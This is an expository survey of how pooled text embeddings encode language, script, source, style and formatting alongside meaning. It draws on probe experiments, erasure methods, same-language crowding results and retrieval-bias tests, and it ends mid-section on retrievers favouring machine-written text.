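# Script, domain and formatting in pooled text embeddings, and why removing one attribute can leave others in place

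## What a text embedding records besides meaning

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings mostly get similar numbers, and search engines, tools that sort documents by topic, and chatbots that look up information before answering all rely on this. But the numbers also reflect the text's language, alphabet, source and writing style, and in some collections these properties affect which texts get similar numbers more than meaning does. Researchers can remove one of these properties from the numbers afterwards, but the others often remain.

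### From text to vector

Suppose someone searches a household-tips site for "red wine on tablecloth", and the most useful page explains how to get Merlot out of linen. The query and the page share almost no words, so a keyword search would miss the page. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how an embedding search can find it. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, a neural network that processes all the tokens together, then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Neighbouring tokens affect these numbers, so "wine" gets a different vector beside "tablecloth" than beside "vineyard". Pooling then merges the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, called the pooled embedding.

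Pooling usually takes the plain average of the token vectors, so for vectors x₁ to xₙ the pooled embedding is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard method. Some models instead use the vector of the first or last token, or learn a weighted average. In tests reported in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), the plain average did best, even against a learned weighting with many extra parameters.

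Most systems then divide the vector by its own length, so that every text's vector has length 1 and only its direction can differ. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product, a·b, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2a·b, so ranking texts by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings* makes this point about its own vectors, which are 3,072 numbers long. To answer the tablecloth query, the site computes the query's vector, compares it with the stored vectors of its pages and returns the pages with the highest scores.

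What counts as "similar" depends on how the model was trained. As Baidya points out, a model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its answer, since the two rarely share their wording. In Baidya's comparison, two models trained on sentence similarity, LaBSE and mMPNet, did well on similarity benchmarks but badly at retrieval.

### Five attributes that are easy to confuse

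*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political scientist who embeds senators' Twitter posts together with summaries of congressional bills and clusters the vectors to find topics. Some of the clusters contain mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries. For this researcher, the source of a text is a nuisance attribute, meaning a property that affects similarity but should not for the task.

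Five such attributes come up again and again, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

| Attribute | What it covers | Two texts that differ mainly in this |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The linguistic system | A Swiss court summary in German and the same summary in French |
| Script | The set of written signs | A Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and the same sentence in Latin letters |
| Domain or source | The kind of material, or the particular collection it comes from | Summaries of one US Supreme Court case from Wikipedia and from LexisNexis |
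| Style | The way the writer phrases things | A terse abstract and a wordy rewrite with the same facts |
| Formatting | Layout and markup around the words | A paragraph with and without stray line breaks from a PDF |

Language and script are the attributes most often confused with each other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) defines a script as a collection of letters and other written signs. Its examples show that scripts and languages don't match one to one: Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian all use Cyrillic, Japanese mixes four scripts, and Turkish moved from the Arabic script to the Latin one. Because the standard assigns every character a script value (with a shared value for characters like commas and digits), software can usually identify a text's script by looking up its characters, but it has to infer the language.

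A text's language does not determine its script. Hindi is usually written in Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters, the script used for English. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation and found that 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. One user wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and not do in the eighth month.

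The effect of script alone is harder to estimate, because most measurements come from the internal states of language models that generate text, not from embedding models. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares the features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a model's internal state into a few active features) picks out for Serbian sentences. The same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic scores 0.58, well short of a perfect match, while unrelated Serbian sentences across the two scripts score 0.28. Changing only the script therefore lowers similarity considerably, but sentences with the same meaning still share many more features than unrelated ones. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, report a sharper separation for Hindi: native and romanized versions of the same sentences activate largely separate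 sets of units. However, they looked only at units that respond selectively to one language, where one would expect surface form to matter most.

The other three attributes overlap in practice. A tweet differs from a bill summary in source, style (informal, abbreviated) and formatting (hashtags, links), so all three vary together in a collection that pools the two. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) divide style further in *STEB*, a benchmark for style embeddings, with separate datasets for genre, register (such as formal or informal), dialect and idiolect, which is one person's writing habits. They also warn that style and meaning may not be fully separable.

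There is less evidence that embeddings record formatting than that they record script or domain. While building a training set, Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, noticed that scientific abstracts contained line breaks left over from PDF files, and that the language model rewriting them often dropped those breaks. An embedding model could have learned to tell originals from rewrites by the line breaks alone, so Adeola normalized the whitespace before training. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how much harm the breaks would have done.

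### A nuisance for one task, the target for another

Whether an attribute is a nuisance depends on the task, and nothing in the vector marks it as one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on the wrong cues, illustrates this with photographs of birds. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, the water in the background is a misleading cue. When the same photographs are classified by habitat, the background is the relevant cue and the bird's features are misleading.

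Wording can affect a text embedding more than facts do. Adeola wanted embeddings that track facts, and tested them with triplets made up of an original abstract, a near-copy with a changed fact, and a long-winded rewrite that keeps every fact. In one triplet, the original describes particles moving outside a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium. An embedding that tracks facts should place the rewrite closer to the original. An off-the-shelf model placed the near-copy closer in 99.58% of 8,327 test triplets, with an average similarity to the original of 0.99, against 0.83 for the rewrite. The test is somewhat hard on the model, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the gap grew with the expansion. But even in the quarter of triplets with the least expansion, the near-copy was closer on average. Further training aimed at this fault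 raised the share of correct orderings from 0.42% to 29.37%, still well under half.

The original model's ranking works well for someone browsing the literature on charged particles near metal surfaces, who would be glad to find the beryllium paper. Someone trying to identify the author of an anonymous text needs a model that captures style. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes averaged token vectors with cosine similarity as the standard baseline in authorship research too, but the models are trained differently. Rivera Soto and colleagues had models search for other texts by the same author and scored them on a scale where 100 means that a correct text always comes first. A model trained on authorship scored 77.64, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top five models on the main general-purpose embedding benchmark, scored 35.17. Weighted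 counts of short character and word sequences, which require no neural network, scored 50.95.

### Directions, projections and covariance

A simple example shows how to describe an attribute's location in an embedding geometrically. Suppose each embedding had only three numbers, one each for immigration, farming and source, with the source number positive for tweets and negative for bills.

| Text | Immigration | Farming | Source |
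|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet on immigration | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bill on immigration | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Tweet on farming | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bill on farming | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Each row has length 1. The similarity between the two immigration texts is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28. The two tweets have no topic in common, but their similarity is 0.64. A search from the immigration tweet therefore ranks the farming tweet above the immigration bill.

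Unlike the toy vectors, real embeddings have no single number that stands for source. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) finds linguistic features in weighted combinations of many dimensions. Such a combination can be written as a direction, a vector v of length 1 whose entries are the weights. The projection of a text's vector x onto v is the part of x that lies along v. Its size is the dot product v·x, and subtracting (v·x)v from x leaves a vector with nothing along v. In the toy case, v is (0, 0, 1), so the subtraction sets the source column to zero. The two immigration texts then have a dot product of 0.36, the two tweets have a dot product of 0, and the search gives the right result. Erasure methods, which change embeddings so that a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from them, build on this subtraction.

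One simple way to find a direction is to average the vectors of each group and take the difference. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) did this for script in *The Latin Substrate*, using Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters. Adding the resulting direction to a language model's internal states switched the script of its output and mostly kept the meaning. Another way, which needs no labels, is to find the direction along which the vectors spread out most, the first principal component. Fan and colleagues computed it for summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French, and it separated the two languages almost exactly, which means that language was the largest difference between texts in that collection.

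Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, we subtract each quantity's average from its value for each text, multiply the two results, and average the products over all texts. A positive covariance means that the quantities tend to be high together, and zero means that they have no straight-line relationship. If we label tweets 1 and bills 0 in the toy case, the label's covariance is 0.4 with the source column and 0 with each topic column. These three values form the cross-covariance vector, (0, 0, 0.4), which points along the source direction. For a two-way label, this vector always points along the line between the two group averages. The topic covariances are 0 because both sources cover both topics equally. If senators mostly tweeted about immigration and mostly wrote bills about farming, the topic columns would also covary with the label, and the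 "source" direction would have a topic component.

### Reading an attribute with a probe

A linear probe tests whether an attribute is present in a set of embeddings. The researcher leaves the embedding model unchanged, trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, and then tests it on unseen texts. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the embedding, w a direction and b a constant, and training finds the w that best separates the groups. Researchers use a linear classifier because similarity to a fixed query is also a dot product, so any attribute a linear probe can detect can also affect a similarity score.

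AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the probe detects the attribute. It is the probability that the probe scores a random text with the attribute higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Gurgurov and colleagues trained probes to tell native from Latin script in the averaged internal states of a language model. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones. Non-linear probes are sometimes only slightly better than linear ones, as *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) found for syntax in the token vectors of three embedding models. But in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) found cases where a linear probe was close to guessing and a non-linear one could still recover much of the attribute. A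 low AUC from one kind of probe therefore does not rule out that another kind could recover the attribute.

### When a readable attribute changes a result

A probe can detect an attribute perfectly even when that attribute doesn't affect any search. Suppose the source column in the toy case shrinks from ±0.8 to ±0.1, and the topic entries rise to 0.995 to keep the vectors the same length. The sign of the source number still identifies every tweet, so a probe gets an AUC of 1.0. But the two immigration texts now have a similarity of 0.98, while the two tweets have a similarity of 0.01.

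Besides the authorship search, Rivera Soto and colleagues ran probes for features of style. They sorted each feature into five equal-sized bands, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Probes on Qwen3-Embedding-8B were right 43% of the time. A fair amount of style is therefore readable from that model's vectors, but the model ranks texts by author worse than a count of character and word sequences does.

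Kiepura and colleagues compared two ways of removing source information from embeddings of US Supreme Court case summaries, which came from three sources. One method used source labels, and the other had to guess the groups. The source was clearly easier to detect after the guessing method, with an AUC of 0.699 against 0.615. Retrieval of matching summaries hardly differed, at 0.787 and 0.800.

A model can also hold the information that a task needs and still answer wrongly. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked a language model whether two names belonged to the same person. When the questions were in Marathi, it recognised 35.1% of true matches with the names in Latin letters and 8.5% with the names in Devanagari. Yet a probe trained only on the Latin cases could find the right answer in the model's internal states for the Devanagari cases, with a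 balanced accuracy (the average over matches and non-matches) of 0.925. A simple spelling comparison did equally well at first, so the team rebuilt the test with non-matching names that looked more alike. The probe then scored 0.908 and the spelling comparison 0.796. Much of the model's error came from its threshold for answering yes, since adding one constant to its score raised its own balanced accuracy from 0.525 to 0.879.

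Testing whether an attribute changes a result requires changing only that attribute. Khullar and colleagues did this for script by having a language model translate 453 health questions into six languages, each in native script and in Latin letters. Other models then sorted the questions by urgency. On average, they scored 5.4 percentage points lower on the versions in Latin letters than on those in native script, though the medical content was the same.

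## How script, domain and formatting enter the vector

A text's script, source or layout can affect its vector at three points. The tokenizer may split the text differently, pooling may strengthen whatever the tokens have in common, and training may leave different kinds of text in different regions of the embedding space. Experiments have examined tokenization and training, though few used ordinary pooled embeddings, and the argument about pooling is based mostly on arithmetic.

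### Different tokens for the same content

The Serbian word for water is "voda" in Latin letters and "вода" in Cyrillic. The o and the a look the same in both spellings, but Unicode gives them different codes, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) works from the codes. The two spellings therefore share no tokens. An encoder first looks up a stored vector for each token, so it starts with unrelated numbers for the same word, and any similarity in the result has to come from training.

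Capital letters cause a milder version of this problem. "Apple" and "apple" are different tokens unless the software lowercases the text first, as it does for "uncased" models. In *To Case or Not to Case*, Lionis, Ju and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of search model on the cased and uncased versions of BERT, a widely used encoder. They tested both on a collection of 8.8 million passages and scored them by how near the top the first relevant passage came, with 100 meaning always first. The uncased model scored 35.77 and the cased one 31.71. Lowercasing all text for the cased model raised its score to 35.45, nearly closing the gap. Lionis and colleagues think the gap is partly due to the collection's queries, which are all in lower case.

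However, their models produce sparse vectors rather than pooled embeddings. Each vector has one entry for each vocabulary item, and most entries are zero, so a capitalised word and its lower-case form can fail to match at all. A pooled embedding has no separate entry for "Apple", so case may well have a smaller effect there.

For spaces there is a test on ordinary embedding models. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, embedded single English words with and without added spaces, computed the similarity of word pairs, and checked how well the ranking of pairs agreed with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. These are the results on 999 pairs that people had rated for similarity:

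| Model | Word alone | Space before | Space on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.502 | 0.523 | 0.550 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.566 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | −0.071 | 0.086 | 0.391 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.568 |

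Spaces affect the embeddings from the OpenAI, Voyage and Qwen models, while MPNet and BGE discard them and Cohere does so almost completely. Ranjan attributes the difference to the tokenizer. The first three use byte-pair encoding, which stores a leading space as part of the token, so "cat" and " cat" are different tokens. MPNet and BGE use WordPiece, which strips the spaces first. Cohere doesn't publish its method but appears to do something similar.

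These numbers probably overstate the effect on longer texts, because a space can change the only token in a one-word input but just one of many in a paragraph. Single words are also unusual input for models trained on sentences. Putting "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised Qwen's correlation from 0.286 to 0.567, more than any arrangement of spaces did.

### What averaging keeps

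Pooling can make a weak attribute strong if every token carries a little of it. Suppose that each token vector in a text is

xᵢ = c + eᵢ,

where c is a shared offset, the same for every token (because they are all in Cyrillic, say), and eᵢ is the part that varies from token to token. The average of n such vectors is

c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

Averaging leaves the offset unchanged, but the varying parts point in different directions and largely cancel. Suppose they are independent, average out to zero and all have length L. The squared length of their sum contains n terms equal to L², plus cross terms eᵢ·eⱼ that are zero on average. Dividing by n² gives their average an expected squared length of L²/n, so its length is about L/√n.

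If each token vector has an offset of length 1 and a varying part of length 5, the offset supplies only 1/26 of a single vector's squared length. Averaging 100 tokens leaves the offset at length 1 but shrinks the varying part to about 0.5. The last column below gives the approximate cosine similarity between two texts that have the same offset and nothing else in common.

| Tokens averaged | Length of offset | Length of varying part | Similarity of two unrelated texts |
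|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The lengths 1 and 5 are only for illustration, and the assumption of independence is too strong. The tokens of a text about farming share a topic as well as a script, and the encoder mixes information between neighbouring tokens, so their varying parts will point partly in the same direction. If the cosine between two varying parts averages just 0.04, the average of 100 of them has length 1.1 instead of 0.5, slightly more than the offset. Averaging therefore best preserves whatever stays constant through a text, including its topic as well as its script or source. It weakens what only a few tokens express, such as a one-word change from magnesium to beryllium in an abstract.

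An offset c also does little harm if every text in the collection has it. Each text's score with a query q is then q·c plus a part that depends on the text. Since q·c is the same for every text, it doesn't affect their order, or affects it only slightly if the vectors are scaled to length 1. The offset matters when only some texts have it, as in a collection that mixes scripts or sources.

The derivation doesn't apply directly to models that use the first token's vector, such as BGE-M3, the multilingual baseline in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). But the first token gets its information through attention, which computes weighted averages over the other tokens, so some of the same cancellation may happen inside the network.

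With long documents, averaging can happen twice. When a text exceeded a model's input limit, Rivera Soto and colleagues cut it into chunks, embedded each chunk and averaged the results. In a comparison of style models on texts in several languages, MSR came first when they cut every text off at a fixed length, but StyleDistance and CISR came first when they averaged chunks. Cutting a text off also removes evidence about its style, so averaging may not fully explain the change in ranking.

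### What training rewards

Many encoders first learn to predict hidden tokens in a sentence from the rest. If the hidden word is the Ukrainian word for "cat", a vector that holds only the meaning isn't enough, because the model has to produce a Ukrainian word in Cyrillic letters. The task therefore favors vectors that record language and script.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LANGSAMP*, tested whether an encoder would need to encode less information about language and script if that information were supplied separately. They continued training XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on text in more than 500 languages and 30 scripts. Just before the prediction step, they added two learned vectors to the encoder's output, one for the sentence's language and one for its script. They dropped both vectors after training, so the finished encoder needs no language or script labels. It scored an average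 of 45.1 at finding the translation of an English Bible verse, compared with 42.9 for a model trained on the same data without the extra vectors. The gains were largest for languages with little training data.

To separate the effects of language and script, the team trained smaller versions on 5% of the data. On Bible verses, the score was 23.2 with neither vector, 24.5 with the language vector and 24.9 with both. The corresponding scores on Tatoeba, another collection of translated sentences, were 68.6, 70.5 and 70.8. The script vector alone also generally helped, but the language vector helped sentence retrieval more. Because the team treated each combination of language and script as a separate entity, the language vector may already have supplied most of the script information, so these results don't show that script matters little.

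The full model also made the vectors of translations more similar for every pair of the ten test languages. For English and Arabic, the similarity rose by 4.7%. Liu and colleagues subtracted each language's average vector before comparing, so this gain excludes any constant offset between the languages. The learned language vectors seem to reflect how languages are related more than which script they use. Urdu's vector was closest to Hindi's, although Urdu uses the Arabic script and Arabic was one of the ten languages. Training a grammatical tagger on Hindi instead of English raised its score on Urdu from 69.7 to 89.7.

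Most embedding models then go through contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The training adjusts the model so that each text scores higher with its partner than with the other texts in the same batch. Fan and colleagues point out that developers often fill a batch from a single source, so that the model has to tell the texts apart by content. In a mixed batch, the model could often find the partner by source alone, since a tweet's partner is usually another tweet.

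Single-source batches prevent that shortcut, but they also do little to remove the source offset during training. If every text in the batch has the same offset, it adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the comparison. Training on pairs that joined a tweet to a bill on the same subject would help remove it, but such pairs are scarce. Different sources can therefore end up in different regions. Multilingual models do train on translation pairs, which draw languages together, but they also train on large amounts of text in one language at a time, which Fan and colleagues say tends to push languages apart. They offer this account as background to their experiments, which use finished models, and did not test it by training models on different kinds of batches.

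Training on meaning does not remove style either. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 models on 96 datasets. The masked language models, which have had only the gap-filling stage of training, all scored higher overall on style than every general-purpose embedding model. The style probes, for which chance is 20%, were right 57.9% of the time on RoBERTa-large and 55.2% on BERT-large, compared with 49.0% on the embedding model E5-large-v2 and 45.6% on another, all-mpnet-base-v2.

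These results may mean that contrastive training weakens style information without removing it, but the models also differ in other ways. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a text-generating model with no embedding training, scored 43.0%, the same as Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The team used the last token's vector for text-generating models but averaged the token vectors for masked language models, so pooling or model type could explain part of the difference.

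*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) holds the topic fixed and varies the style. It starts from 96 versions of one story about a bus journey in Paris. Three language models rewrote each version in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, and thirteen embedding models embedded the results. In a two-dimensional map of one model's vectors, the three sets of rewrites overlap heavily but not completely, and the Céline set stands out most. This is consistent with style having a modest effect on top of a shared topic. The study's clustering scores add little evidence, because their average of 0.66 is below the 0.69 that results from putting all the texts into a single cluster.

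Sharing a name can also make two texts' embeddings more similar. For *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) wrote three short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story in different words, with Jelani in place of Alejandro. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 19 embedding models, 18 rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two stories with the same plot. But the Alejandro stories also share other words, such as "injured" and "food", so the name may not be the only cause.

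Their larger test avoids this problem. They took plot summaries of films and made 20 versions of each, which differed only in the randomly chosen names of people and countries. The average similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the model. A score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less sensitive to names, because some models give high scores to almost everything. The two GTE models, which scored about 0.95 here, gave at least 0.90 to every pair of bird stories tested. Names can also be part of what a text is about. Manchanda and Shivaswamy note that removing Einstein's name from an article about him would make no sense.

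### Direct tests of formatting

Controlled tests of formatting are few, and most of them use tables, since software can easily write the same table in many formats. In the most thorough one, Bhandari, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability*, wrote out the same tables as CSV, HTML, Markdown, JSON, XML, LaTeX and about a dozen other forms. They then measured how often a search returned the right table first. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the worst and best forms were far apart for each of the three dense models (those that give each text a single vector in which most entries are non-zero):

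| Model | Worst form | Right table first | Best form | Right table first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | HTML | 9% | Tab-separated text | 25% |
| ReasonIR | Rows in random order | 22% | XML | 37% |
| BGE-M3 | Rows in random order | 22% | Text with pipe symbols | 31% |

XML was the best format for ReasonIR, so markup is not harmful in itself. For MPNet, the gap between HTML and tab-separated text is large, but part of it may come from length, since HTML tags take up tokens and can push the last rows of a long table past a model's input limit. BGE-M3 is also sensitive to layout, even though it does not average its tokens.

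Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether a format moves every table's vector in the same way. For each format, they measured the shift from a table's average vector across all formats, and split it into a constant part, shared by all tables, and a part that varies by table. With MPNet, two formats that add column descriptions had a constant part of about 0.65 and a varying part of 0.40 to 0.45. The constant part was also larger for HTML, LaTeX and XML, though by less. Shuffling rows or columns produced shifts that mostly varied by table. Each model's pattern was similar across three datasets, so it seems to depend more on the model and the format than on the tables.

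The constant part is like the shared offset in the pooling example. It should hardly affect the ranking if all the tables are in HTML, but it can separate HTML tables from CSV tables in a mixed collection. The table-specific part can change rankings even when all the tables share one format.

Another table experiment found much less sensitivity to format. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, gave each question one table with the answer and several near-copies without it. Across six formats, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right table first for 19% to 26% of questions, and a table from the right group first for 76% to 86%. They call this broadly stable. However, the models were close to guessing among the near-copies in every format, so the test had little room to show that format affects the choice of the right table. It also used fewer than 100 questions,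 so a gap of seven points is only a handful of questions. The newer model may be less sensitive than MPNet, but this test can't establish that.

Changing the format often also changes the content. In *How Can AI Find My Model?*, Botello, Padilla and colleagues (2026) searched 40 simulation models stored as XML, as more compact JSON, and as JSON with a written description added. For questions that named specific concepts, the first five results contained on average 54%, 59% and 71% of the relevant models. The larger gain came from adding the description, which changed the content. Converting XML to JSON also dropped some material. The study used only 15 questions in all.

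Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, can misread words or produce faulty formatting. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) treats these two kinds of error separately. Severe misreading cut performance by nearly half for most search methods, including BGE-M3. Faulty formatting left questions about plain text largely unaffected but did more damage to questions about tables, formulas and charts, where the layout is part of the meaning.

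Repeated formatting can also have little effect on embedding models. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) compares an embedding search with BM25, a standard keyword method, on software projects whose problem reports follow a template with fixed headers and checklists. In one project, the template text led BM25 to return the same few files for almost every query, but it largely did not affect the embedding model. Stripping the templates roughly halved the embedding model's lead, from 0.369 to 0.175, entirely because BM25 improved.

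How a user phrases a query matters somewhat more. When *MultiConIR* (2025) changes queries from instructions to descriptions, embedding models reverse 9% to 15% of their preferences between texts, compared with 16% for BM25. This test changes wording rather than layout. Few tests of headings, bullet lists and bold type in ordinary prose are as controlled as those on tables. Related newer benchmarks include *SAGE* (2025), which covers character-level noise in documents, and *TEmBed-T* (2026), which compares Markdown with CSV, but only for tables.

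## How these attributes distort search, clustering and classification

Search, clustering and linear classification all rely on dot products. An attribute changes their results when it affects the dot product more than a difference in meaning does. The best measurements are of language and the source of a text. The evidence on script and formatting is less direct, because script almost never varies alone in these experiments and formatting usually varies with the source.

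### What goes into a similarity score

Fan and colleagues describe an embedding as a sum of four parts. In simplified notation,

x = m + c + u + e,

where m comes from the meaning of interest (such as the topic), c from attributes for which the researcher has labels, u from attributes without labels, and e is noise. The line between c and u depends on the researcher's records and not on the model. Script belongs to c if someone has labelled it, and to u otherwise. Fan and colleagues also assume that the four parts are uncorrelated, which is false if, for example, senators tweet mostly about one topic.

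The dot product of two texts then has sixteen terms:

x₀·x₁ = m₀·m₁ + c₀·c₁ + u₀·u₁ + e₀·e₁
+ (m₀·c₁ + c₀·m₁) + (m₀·u₁ + u₀·m₁) + (c₀·u₁ + u₀·c₁)
+ six terms that pair noise with another part.

Only m₀·m₁ compares the meanings. The term c₀·c₁ raises the similarity of two texts that share a labelled attribute, such as two tweets, and u₀·u₁ does the same for unlabelled attributes. Mixed terms such as m₀·c₁ are zero when the topic's direction is at right angles to the attribute's direction, but they matter when the two overlap. If "immigration" points slightly towards "tweet", every tweet scores slightly higher for a query about immigration, even if the tweet is about farming.

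If we ignore the mixed terms and the noise, this means that a wrong text outranks the right one whenever its lead in the attribute terms, h, is larger than the right text's lead in the meaning term, g. In the toy example with tweets and bills, g was 0.36 and h was 1.28, so the farming tweet ranked above the immigration bill. With the source numbers at ±0.1, g was 0.99 and h was only 0.02, so the search worked. An attribute therefore does the most harm among texts that are almost equally relevant, where g is small.

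Clustering has the same problem, since the squared distance between two texts depends on their dot product. A common method, k-means, divides texts into a chosen number of groups to minimize the total squared distance from each text to its group's average. Splitting the four toy texts into two groups by source gives a total of 0.72, while splitting them by topic gives 2.56. K-means therefore groups them by source, as it partly does with real tweets and bills.

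In a larger test, Fan and colleagues grouped newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders into 21 clusters, the same number as there were policy topics. They measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. With the embedding model MPNet, removing source information raised purity from 0.334 to 0.481. Source therefore caused part of the mismatch between clusters and topics, but about half of the texts were still in a cluster with a different main topic.

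### Same-language crowding

Same-language crowding occurs when irrelevant texts in the query's language fill the top of a result list. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, measured it with Belebele, which has 488 passages, each in many languages. They used ten of the languages, for a pool of 4,880 texts. Every question has ten correct results, because the passage that answers it appears once in each language.

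For each of 900 Chinese questions, the team took the top 20 results from multilingual-e5-large, a model that averages its token vectors. They removed the correct passages, which belong in the results, and counted the languages of the rest. An irrelevant Chinese passage may be there only because it is Chinese. On average, 17.36 wrong results remained per question, and 16.96 of them (97.7%) were in Chinese.

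The number of Chinese texts can't explain this, because each language supplies a tenth of the pool and a search that ignored language would put about 1.7 Chinese texts among the 17. Subject can't explain it either. Every Chinese passage has nine translations in the same pool, so if a wrong passage ranked high for its subject, its translations should have ranked nearby.

The crowding also displaced correct results. Wrong passages took 17.36 of the 20 places, leaving room for only 2.64 of the ten correct ones. Kim and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to rebuild every vector from its active features, after switching off those that are active in nearly every text of a language. Wrong results fell to 13.17, of which 5.32 (40.4%) were Chinese, and correct results rose to 6.83. Rebuilding the vectors without switching anything off had almost no effect. Even after the editing, the Chinese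 share was about four times what a search that ignores language would give.

It is less clear how much of this is due to script. Kim and colleagues point out that languages with distinctive scripts tended to gain most from the editing. Chinese fits this pattern well, with its Recall@20, the share of correct passages among the first 20 results, rising from 0.26 to 0.68. But Russian, which uses Cyrillic, rose only from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same passages, a smaller gain than for any of the five languages in Latin letters. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, but this evidently did not draw the two languages together much, since before the editing, Chinese questions retrieved an average of only 0.003 wrong Japanese passages, compared with 0.216 Portuguese ones.

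### Short, early and literal matches

Length, word order and spelling can also affect a document's retrieval score more than whether it answers the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), using Wikipedia texts in which annotators had marked individual facts. They turned the facts into questions, such as who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity, and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For each kind of difference, they compared the two documents' scores in 250 pairs.

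The search models scored an answer sentence higher alone than with the rest of its article, and higher at the start of a document than later. They also scored a document higher when it spelled a name as the question did. For a question about "Seyhun", a text with that short form scored higher than the same text with "Houshang Seyhoun". Repeating the name also raised the score, but by less.

Fayyaz and colleagues report these differences as t-statistics, the average difference divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above 1.97 is unlikely to arise by chance. Matching the short form of a name gave 14.4 for a version of the Contriever model trained on labelled search data and 16.6 for the Dragon+ model. A t-statistic measures how reliable an effect is, so a small effect can have a high value if it is very consistent.

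A further test combined the biases. One document named the subject twice and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, but with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The document with the answer scored higher in only one of 250 cases for the original Contriever, three for Dragon+ and 20 (8%) for ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight models.

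The test is deliberately harsh. In the example about the game, the unrelated sentences describe a town in Nigeria, so most of the document with the answer is off topic, while the competing document is at least about the right game. Ordinary searches will not fail as often as nine times in ten, but documents that mention the answer once among other topics are common, and so are short texts that repeat a name.

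Fayyaz and colleagues think that pooling causes the preference for short texts, because unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. Averaging would have this effect, but pooling can't be the only cause of the combined failure, because ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, chose the document with the answer in only 19 of the 250 cases.

These errors can carry over to a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document with the answer. When it received the rival document, its accuracy was slightly lower than with no document. When the team added a sentence containing a false answer to the rival document, the search models still ranked it first every time, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by as much as 34% compared with no document.

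### Text written by language models

Some search models rank machine-written text above human text with the same content. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 14 test sets that pair each human passage with a rewrite by the language model Llama 2, meant to keep its meaning. They put both versions in one pool and compared their shares of the top five results, giving higher ranks more weight.

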